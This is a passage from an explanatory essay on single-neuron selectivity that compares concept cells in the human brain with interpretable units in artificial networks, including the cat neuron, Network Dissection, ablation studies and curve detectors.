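Other human recordings suggest that "context-independent" is too strong as a general description. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that cells change what they represent between spatial and memory tasks. Bausch and colleagues also recorded cells that responded to a picture in one task but not to the same picture in another. Cells that respond to Jackie Chan may therefore respond the same way in a new story about him, even though a new task can change what makes them fire.

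### Faces that look alike

Runnan Cao, Shuo Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation of why some cells respond to several people. They propose that such a cell responds to a region of visual feature space, meaning that it fires to any face whose features fall within certain limits, regardless of whose face it is.

For example, suppose a cell fires only to faces with a width between 2 and 4 and a forehead height between −1 and 1, where zero is average. It would respond to an actress at (3, 0), to a similar-looking co-star at (2.5, 0.5), and just as well to a stranger within those ranges. It would not respond to a face at (3, −2), whereas the cells that Chang and Tsao described would respond equally to (3, 0) and (3, −2).

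The cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow fits either explanation. Other cells are harder for the feature account to explain. In a 2014 review, Rey and colleagues mention one that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who are close associates in the *Star Wars* films but look nothing alike. The feature account also doesn't explain responses to spoken names, or why patients' relatives are more likely than strangers to excite a cell.

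About half of the hippocampal cells that respond to a person's picture, and most of those in the amygdala, do not respond to the person's name. Some of these may be feature cells that researchers mistook for concept cells. Both kinds could exist, and the choice of pictures affects which kind a study is likely to find. Pictures of a patient's friends and favourite actors are good for finding concept cells, while feature cells are easier to recognise in a test with many similar and dissimilar faces. Researchers could compare the two more fairly by testing each cell with the person's name and with pictures of strangers who resemble the person.

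### Why nobody has switched the cells off

No experiment described here removed or silenced a concept cell to see what a patient could no longer remember. In Cerf's game, the units affected what appeared on a screen, but only because the researchers had connected them to it.

The best causal evidence comes from people with damage to the whole region. They have trouble with new memories, and some can describe only fragments of past or imagined experiences. But the damage destroys all the other cells there too, so it doesn't show that losing concept cells causes these problems. Epilepsy surgery can't show this either, because surgeons remove a piece of tissue rather than only the cells that respond to a particular person.

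A more precise test would be very difficult in patients. Researchers can't choose where the electrodes go or move them afterwards to look for better cells, and they can't easily be sure that a wire is still recording the same cell from one day to the next.

A deeper problem is that the cells are scattered, so a current strong enough to affect several of them would disturb many concepts at once. If researchers could silence 1,000 cells near the wires, and 0.2% of cells respond to Aniston, they would silence about two of the 2 million cells that respond to her, and the patient probably wouldn't notice.

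Researchers can interfere with brain cells much more freely in animals than in people, but Quian Quiroga wrote in 2019 that nobody had found cells like these in other species. Since then, researchers have found hippocampal cells in marmosets, which are small monkeys, that respond to a particular individual's face or voice. If researchers could silence enough of the cells that respond to one companion without affecting those that respond to others, they could test whether a marmoset needs them to remember that companion.

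## Cat neurons and object detectors in artificial networks, 2012 to 2017

The first artificial unit to become famous came out of a question about learning. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a network could develop a "grandmother neuron" for faces without being told which pictures contained faces. They cited the 2005 recordings as evidence that brains may contain such cells. They suggested that if a network could learn to detect faces this way, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

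### The face, cat and body units

The team, from Google and Stanford, took one still from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Their network was an autoencoder, which turns a picture into a set of activations and then rebuilds the picture from them. Training used no labels and adjusted a billion weights to reduce the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one, plus a penalty that favoured sparse activity.

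The design alternated layers modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores.

The researchers needed labels afterwards to find out what the units responded to. They assembled 37,000 test pictures, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded the best accuracy at separating faces from other pictures. They reported the unit with the highest accuracy. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, with the same proportion of relevant pictures.

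| Method | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "no" every time | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 templates cut from training pictures | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.8% | 76.7% |

The cat unit was therefore ten percentage points more accurate than a unit that never fires. The cat test had 10,000 cats and 18,409 other pictures, so an accuracy of 74.8% means that the unit's hits outnumbered its false alarms by about 2,840. If it fired to half of the cats, for example, it would also have fired to about 2,160 other pictures, and 70% of the pictures it fired to would have shown cats. If only one picture in 100 showed a cat, that share would be about 4% for the same unit.

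Le and colleagues had other evidence for the face unit. It kept responding when they moved, resized or rotated faces, although they tested each kind of change with only 10 faces. They also searched by computer for the image that would excite the unit most, and the result looked like a blurry face.

### What picking the best unit does to the claim

The researchers used the same pictures to choose the best unit, set its threshold and report its accuracy. A safer method would be to choose the unit with half of the pictures and score it with the other half, much as the 2005 experimenters kept screening and testing separate.

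Luck alone can't explain the result, though. With 37,000 pictures, chance typically changes a unit's accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, so even the best of a million useless units would gain only one or two points by luck. The researchers also picked the best untrained unit and the best template in the same way, and both did worse.

It is less clear what the winning units detected. The faces came from one collection of photographs and the other pictures from another, so a unit could score well by responding to a difference in how the photographs were framed. Searching for the highest accuracy would favour such units. This is less worrying for faces, because the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5% when the researchers removed pictures with faces from the training set and retrained the network. They did not report a similar control for cats.

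The network developed the cat unit without labels, but the researchers needed 10,000 labelled images of cats to find it. Their search would also have turned up a best cat detector even if the network represented cats by a pattern across thousands of units, because one of those units would still detect cats better by itself than any of the others.

### How it became the cat neuron

The publicity emphasized the cat unit, although the paper discusses faces first and the cat unit was the least accurate of the three. On Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012) compared the network to a "newborn brain" watching YouTube for a week and reported that one of its neurons had learned to respond strongly to cats. In the *New York Times*, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012) said that the network "taught itself to recognize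 cats" and quoted Dean: "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated the claim.

Markoff also reported that Ng was cautious about comparisons with biology. Ng compared the network's parameters to synapses, but called the analogy "loose and frankly awful".

The publicity also mentioned a large improvement at naming objects in photographs. Accuracy on a test with about 22,000 categories had risen from 9.3% to 15.8%, and Dean and Ng attributed the gain to unlabelled data. But the researchers had trained this version of the network further with labelled pictures, and according to the paper, the same design reached 13.6% with labelled pictures alone. The unlabelled pictures therefore added only 2.2 of the 6.5 points.

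### Random mixtures of units

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single units are special by comparing them with random mixtures of units.

A picture's activations in a layer with 256 units are a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space. A mixture of units is another direction, and the picture's score along that direction is a weighted sum of the activations. For example, if two units have activations of 5 and 1, the direction (1, 0) gives a score of 5, which is the first unit's activation. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8.

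Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with randomly weighted mixtures of units. For each, they looked at the highest-scoring pictures from a set that the network had not been trained on. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a rounded stroke at the bottom. The top pictures for one random mixture were nearly all 5s. In AlexNet too, the top pictures for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning was in the whole space of activations and not in individual units.

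This threatened the usual way of studying networks, which was to collect the pictures that activated a unit most and name what they had in common. If a random mixture of units passes this test just as easily, passing it doesn't show that a unit is dedicated to anything. We can describe a place by its distance north and east of a town, or along any other two perpendicular lines, and neither description is more correct. Perhaps the individual units were an equally arbitrary way to describe a layer's activity. Units in the next layer add up weighted activations, so they can use a mixture as easily as a single unit.

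However, the researchers judged the pictures' similarity by eye and did not measure it. They also acknowledged that the pictures with the highest activations don't explain how the network responds to the rest. Similar pictures usually produce similar activations, so the pictures furthest along almost any direction will probably look alike, even if the direction doesn't stand for anything. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the test was too easy to pass than that single units have no special role.

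The paper is better known for showing that tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues tested the network from the cat study, among others. They trained a car detector on that network's top layer, then altered pictures of cars so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The detector no longer recognised the cars.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

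The cat study had searched for units that detected three things chosen in advance. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues asked people what each unit responded to. They studied two convolutional networks with the same design. One was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and the other was trained on 2.4 million pictures to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores. The scene network received no object labels.

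They first removed parts of each picture for as long as the scene network could still recognise the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom pictures, but a wall remained in only 28%. A bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore pictures. The network clearly relied on objects, but this did not show whether it had a separate unit for each one.

For every unit, the researchers showed online workers the 60 pictures that activated it most, with the relevant regions marked. Workers named the common theme and picked out the pictures that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their pictures. Themes in early layers were mostly colours and simple patterns, while objects were more common in later layers.

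The last convolutional layer of the scene network had 256 units. Fifteen of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type. Another 115 did not detect objects. The object network, whose training pictures included many animals, had 15 units that detected dogs.

The 75% figure is a kind of precision, measured only on the 60 pictures that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou and colleagues also tested the units on pictures in which people had outlined every object, and found that many units located their objects well.

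They then asked why the network had developed detectors for some objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a type of scene. This partly answers Marr's complaint that finding a grandmother cell would not tell us why it exists, since a network that has to recognise bedrooms benefits from detecting beds. But the correlation doesn't show that the network uses any particular bed unit. Researchers later tested that by removing units.

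### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit is slow, and it relies on their impressions of a few pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced these judgements with an automatic score. They combined several collections of labelled pictures into a set called Broden, with 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. In most of the pictures, people had outlined the pixels each label applied to.

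For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the picture and counted the unit as active wherever it exceeded that level. Then they compared the active region with the region that people had labelled, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

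In each picture, M is the region where the unit is active and L is the region with the label. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them, each summed over the relevant pictures. Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels and a unit is active on 600 pixels, 200 of which are on lamps. Together the two regions cover 1,000 + 600 − 200 = 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,400, or 0.14. The unit's precision is 33% and its recall is 20%. The IoU is lower than either because both false positives and misses reduce it.

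Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its highest IoU for any label was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient: if a unit were active on 1,000 pixels and lamps covered 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough, even though over 92% of the active region would be outside the lamps. But a much higher threshold would wrongly exclude some units for common things. If walls covered 10% of all pixels, a unit active on 0.5% of pixels, all of them on walls, would score only 0.05. The researchers reported that different thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared.

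*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, counts the units of each type in each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The counts include only units whose theme some people had described and others had confirmed. The last column gives the share of those units for which people also accepted the automatic label.

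| Layer | All units | Units with a confirmed theme | Colour or texture | Object | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy would lead us to expect the move from colours and textures to objects. The automatic labels were less reliable than people's descriptions. In the last layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions other people had written.

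The network's task also affected what its units detected. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. When the researchers retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs began responding to waterfalls.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues could use an automatic score to count the detectors among single units and among random mixtures of units. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the two counts should be similar.

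They applied a random rotation to the space of activations in the last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 mixtures of those units. A rotation changes the axes but loses no information. Suppose a layer has one unit for lamps and one for beds, so a lamp produces (4, 0) and a bed produces (0, 4). Rotating by 45 degrees replaces the units with (lamp + bed)/√2 and (bed − lamp)/√2. The lamp now produces (2.8, −2.8) and the bed (2.8, 2.8). The first new unit responds equally to both, but the two units together still distinguish them, and rotating back recovers the original numbers.

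After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other networks, and the number fell in both.

The rotation did not make the network less capable, since the next layer can reverse it. The researchers also retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations, without first reversing the rotation. Its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

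The result is good evidence that units match human concepts more often than random mixtures do. It is also compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw. In one example from the longer paper, the top pictures for a mixture consistently showed heads, but the mixture had a lower IoU across the whole dataset than the best single unit for heads. Someone who looked only at the top pictures could easily have thought the mixture detected heads as well as the single unit.

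But the test could find only concepts labeled in Broden, so it would miss a mixture that detected anything else. It also compared units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit. In language models, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found such directions easier to interpret than neurons.

The retraining result also shows that a network can do well without units that people can interpret. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in one network while its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. A more accurate network therefore won't necessarily have more units "for" things.

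### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. When they used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096. They inferred that this unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews made them mostly positive or negative, though some were mixed, such as one that began "Great little item" and then complained. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier could do almost as well without the unit. On the same film reviews, its accuracy was 92.28% with all the units, 91.46% with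 only the sentiment unit and 91.77% with every unit except that one. On another collection, most of 1,000 random groups of 100 units did better than the sentiment unit alone. So the unit held enough information to classify most reviews, but other units held much of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs and did not test whether the language model could still write positive and negative reviews without it. Fixing the unit's value provides better evidence about how the model writes reviews, but it shows only that changing the unit can change the text, not that the model needs the unit to write a positive or negative review.

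## Testing whether selective units matter, 2017 to 2021

To learn whether a network needs a unit, researchers have to remove it from the network itself, which Donnelly and Roegiest did not do with the sentiment unit. Researchers usually do this by setting the unit's activation to zero for every input, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and measuring how much worse the network does at its task.

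### What an ablation can show

Suppose a network has two bed units, each of which outputs 4 for a picture with a bed and 0 for any other picture. The network answers "bedroom" if the two outputs add up to at least 3. Removing either unit changes nothing, because the other still outputs 4, but with both removed the network never answers "bedroom". If the network instead required a total of at least 6, removing either unit would do as much damage as removing both. The units respond identically in both cases, so nobody could predict from their responses alone what removing one unit would do.

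The case in which either bed unit is enough illustrates He and colleagues' warning that a network can compensate for a missing part. Real networks also have this redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network in which several units represented some of the same features. Its performance could recover to within four percentage points of its original level after it lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. An ablation can also miss a unit's role if the test leaves out the inputs for which the network needs that unit.

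A drop in performance is more informative, but it shows only that the rest of the trained network depends on the unit, not what the unit contributes.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Researchers had drawn attention to many selective units without checking whether these mattered more to the network than other units did. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

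selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the image class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

The researchers tested three networks: a small one that recognised handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted small pictures into ten classes, and a 50-layer network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed units one at a time and measured the change in the network's loss, its error over all the test pictures. Then they compared the ranking of units by selectivity with their ranking by how much removing them raised the loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings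 were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the ten-class network, so in the ten-class network, removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Highly selective units were no more important than others in the 1,000-class network either.

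The index can be low for a useful unit. A unit that responds equally to five of ten classes and not at all to the rest scores only 0.38, although its response always rules out half the classes. On average, it provides about twice as much information about the class as a unit that responds to just one of the ten and scores 1. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with a measure of this information and got similar results.

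They also found that depending heavily on individual units can be a sign that a network will do poorly on new pictures. They trained some networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the answers. As they removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned the correct labels. Among 200 networks that had all learned the same correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

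Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on studying them "may be misleading". However, they acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects wheels will respond to cars, lorries and bicycles, so its selectivity index will be lower than that of a unit that responds only to cars, even if it detects wheels perfectly.

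### Damage to single classes

A small drop in overall accuracy can hide large drops in particular categories. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

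If all 365 classes are equally common, a loss of 50 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points (50 ÷ 365). By that measure, a unit whose removal lowered accuracy on every class by 0.2 points would look more important.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Almost any change to a network will hurt a few of the 365 classes by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, using the same kind of rotation as in the earlier test of object detectors. Removing a mixture hurt the worst-hit classes less than removing a single unit did, so the damage was not just a result of picking the worst class.

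These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the class that suffered most. A program given a unit's selectivity for each class could predict which class would suffer most 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. A unit's responses therefore help predict which class will suffer most from its removal, although the prediction was usually wrong.

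Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, started with a class and looked for the units it depended on. They took VGG-16, a network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, and removed the 512 units in its last convolutional layer one at a time. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses, according to an automatic labelling method based on Network Dissection.

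They then removed whole groups of units and tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would be right half the time. Without the four most important units, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing larger groups gave these results:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
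| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers ranked the units on one set of pictures and measured the drop in accuracy on another, a precaution the cat study did not take. They also repeated the experiment for every class. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

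The top 20 units for ski resorts also affect how well the network recognises other classes. Choosing 20 units for each of 365 classes fills 7,300 places from only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. The fall in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is also too large to come from ski resorts alone. Even if the network had recognised every ski resort before and none afterwards, this would have lowered accuracy by only 1 ÷ 365, or 0.27 percentage points.

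Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched human concepts tended to be important to many classes. This helps explain the disagreement about selectivity. A unit may be very selective for snow but less selective for any one class of scene, because many kinds of scene contain snow.

Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generated pictures of churches, this time choosing units by their labels instead of by the damage their removal caused. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. These effects matched the units' labels, which is better evidence about what the units do than finding that they respond to what their labels describe. But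 nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

An ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit it had during training. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

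loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The average selectivity uses the same index as in the 2018 study. Training favours selective units if α is positive and discourages them if it is negative. The researchers left out the output layer, which has to be selective because it has one unit for each answer.

They trained 20 copies of a network for each value of α on small pictures from 200 classes. With ordinary training (α = 0), the average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy on new pictures was 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Accuracy fell below the ordinary level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less.

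Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest α tested, and by α = 5 accuracy had fallen to about 25%. Discouraging selectivity did far less harm at the same strength, even though it also gave the network a second goal, which may make it worse at the first. In another network, which sorted pictures into ten classes, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%.

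A network might get around the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures and found that, on average, these also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best mixtures remained about as selective as before, so the penalty may have spread class information across units there instead of removing it.

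The experiments show that a network can classify pictures well without highly class-selective units, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has. The penalty applied only to selectivity for classes, so a network could satisfy it and still have good detectors for features that many classes share.

### Why measures of selectivity disagree

All these results depend on how researchers measure selectivity. Gale and colleagues, who included Bowers, compared the measures using AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. They examined 2,239 units in the last layer before the output. Of these, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the index that Morcos and colleagues used, so most of the layer was highly selective by that measure. But when Gale and colleagues looked at the 60 photographs that activated each unit most, they found only 14 units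 for which more than 90% of the photographs came from one class.

A unit in the layer before that responded to Monarch butterflies. The different measures lead to very different conclusions about it:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Precision among the 60 most activating photographs | 98% |
| Recall at the same threshold | 5% |
| Precision at the threshold that best balances hits and false alarms | About 1% |

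Of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most, 59 showed Monarchs. But AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the other 1,182 were outside the top 60, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold would include more Monarchs but also many other photographs, which outnumbered those of Monarchs by about 580 to 1. If the unit's activation exceeded the lower threshold for 94% of Monarchs and only 12% of the rest, which sounds like good discrimination, the photographs above the threshold would be about 1,170 of Monarchs and 86,000 of other things.

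The selectivity index doesn't reveal this problem because it compares averages. The unit's average activation for Monarchs was about 39, so an index of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for all other photographs. That average can be low even if tens of thousands of them activate the unit, as long as hundreds of thousands don't.

Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as an object detector if, at some threshold, it responds to most pictures of the object and has more hits than false alarms. They judged that none of the units they examined in AlexNet's hidden layers qualified. The standard is demanding for rare objects: a monarch butterfly detector could respond to fewer than 0.2% of other photographs. No single unit has to be this reliable for the network to work, because the next layer can combine evidence from many units.

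They therefore accept that removing a selective unit can hurt recognition of the matching class more than of others, but they don't think this makes the unit an object detector. The Monarch unit probably responds to features that are more common in Monarchs than in other things. It could help the network recognise Monarchs even if it can't identify one by itself.

Bowers and others had previously found units with perfect precision and recall for particular words or letters, but in small networks that had to remember several words at once. In such a network, keeping the units for different words separate avoids Földiák's "ghosts". AlexNet has to name only one thing per picture. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in size between the networks could also explain the result.

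### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

Researchers can check an interpretation of a unit with numerical scores or by testing whether it helps people predict what the unit will do. Leavitt and Morcos had complained elsewhere that research on interpreting networks relied on intuition and too rarely tested falsifiable claims. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled test of such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

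Participants saw example pictures for a unit in a network called Inception V1, including some that activated it strongly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The examples included ordinary photographs and synthetic images that a computer had adjusted to activate the unit as much as possible, like the blurry face in the cat study. Researchers often publish such synthetic images to show what a unit has learned to detect.

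In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple comparison. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between people who knew about these networks and people who didn't.

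People did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that published examples are not far from typical, at least on this task.

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to find out how well people could do at best. Of the two new photographs, one was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least. Someone who had seen nine Monarchs as examples for Gale's unit would nearly always choose correctly by picking the Monarch, even without knowing that the unit also responds to tens of thousands of photographs of other things. A score of 92% therefore shows that people can tell apart the photographs that activate a unit most and least, but not that they understand the rest of its behaviour or how the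 network uses it.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

It is hard to judge whether ablation leads to the right explanation of a network when nobody knows the right explanation. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by trying neuroscientists' methods on a computer chip, which engineers already understand at every level.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes a simulation of the 6502 chip detailed enough to run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only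 one game, so one might be tempted to call a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The name "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be wrong, because the chip has no transistors set aside for particular programs, as Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out. A transistor is a switch that helps carry out some small operation, such as adding two numbers. If *Donkey Kong* needs that operation to start and the other two games don't, removing the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. Removing it would also stop any other program that needed the operation, so testing a fourth game might show that the transistor wasn't specific to *Donkey Kong*. To explain the result, we would have to know which operation the transistor helps carry out and why the game uses it.

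The same mistake is possible with artificial networks. If Zhou and colleagues had tested only youth hostels, airfields and waterfalls, they might have concluded that their bed unit was a youth hostel unit. They could avoid that mistake because they tested 365 classes and looked at what the unit responded to.

However, ablation could be more informative in a trained network than in the chip. The engineers designed the chip before anyone had written *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*, and the differences between the games are in the programs that the chip runs. A trained network has no separate program for recognising ski resorts. It does so using its weights, which training adjusted partly for that purpose. A unit could therefore come to specialise in a class, as a transistor could not in a game.

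The experiments also differed in how much damage they caused and how finely they measured it. Disabling a transistor stopped all three games about as often as it stopped none, and the test recorded only whether each game started. Removing one unit from the scene classifier changed its overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, but researchers could measure how much accuracy fell for each of 365 classes. This shows what depends on a unit in much more detail than a yes or no for three games.

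## Curve detectors and the Donald Trump neuron, 2020 to 2021

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used connections between units to find out what the units do in Inception V1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They worked out what the units in neighbouring layers respond to, then examined the weights connecting those units. They call a group of units and the weights that connect them a circuit.

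All six authors worked at OpenAI, and a year later they all helped write the CLIP study that reported the Donald Trump neuron. The circuits research shows how some units get their responses from earlier units, while the CLIP study mostly shows what its units respond to.

### Windows above wheels

One unit in the later middle layers of Inception V1 responds to cars. It receives input from three units in the layer before it, which respond respectively to car windows, wheels and car bodies. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position where the earlier unit might respond, so a car part can excite the car unit in one position and not in another. The weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

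For example, suppose windows and wheels each add 2 to the car unit's sum if they are in the expected half of the grid and subtract 1 if in the other half. An upright car scores 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car scores −1 − 1 = −2, which the activation function turns into zero. If the weights were the same at every position, the unit would respond equally to both cars.

Marr had complained that finding a hand cell did not show how a brain could build one from simpler cells. The car circuit shows this for one step, although the window and wheel units still need explaining. The layer after the car unit is harder to interpret because it spreads information about cars over several units that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

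They also found a circuit that helps explain invariance. Over several layers, some units respond to dog heads that face left and others to dog heads that face right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Both groups then excite a later unit, which responds to dog heads facing either way. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar scheme for complex cells but could only infer the connections. In Inception V1, researchers can test their interpretation of a circuit by changing it. When Olah's group removed a unit that responds to right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

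### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study of any units in Inception V1 was *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined ten units in an early layer that respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different angle. They chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful units. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layers detect edges, but many doubted reports of units for ears or cars, and curves lie in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these units from the picture.

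Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | When a computer adjusts an image to excite a unit as much as possible, the result shows curves |
| Photographs | The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle |
| Drawings | A unit responds to drawn curves near its preferred angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
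| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one unit's response fades and the next unit's response grows |
| Incoming weights | The weights amount to a method of detecting curves |
| Later units | The units that receive signals from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Handwritten weights | Units with weights that the researchers chose themselves behave much like the originals |

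Physiologists had long used photographs, drawings and rotation to study nerve cells. The last three kinds of evidence require knowing the network's weights, and they concern how the response arises and what the network might use it for.

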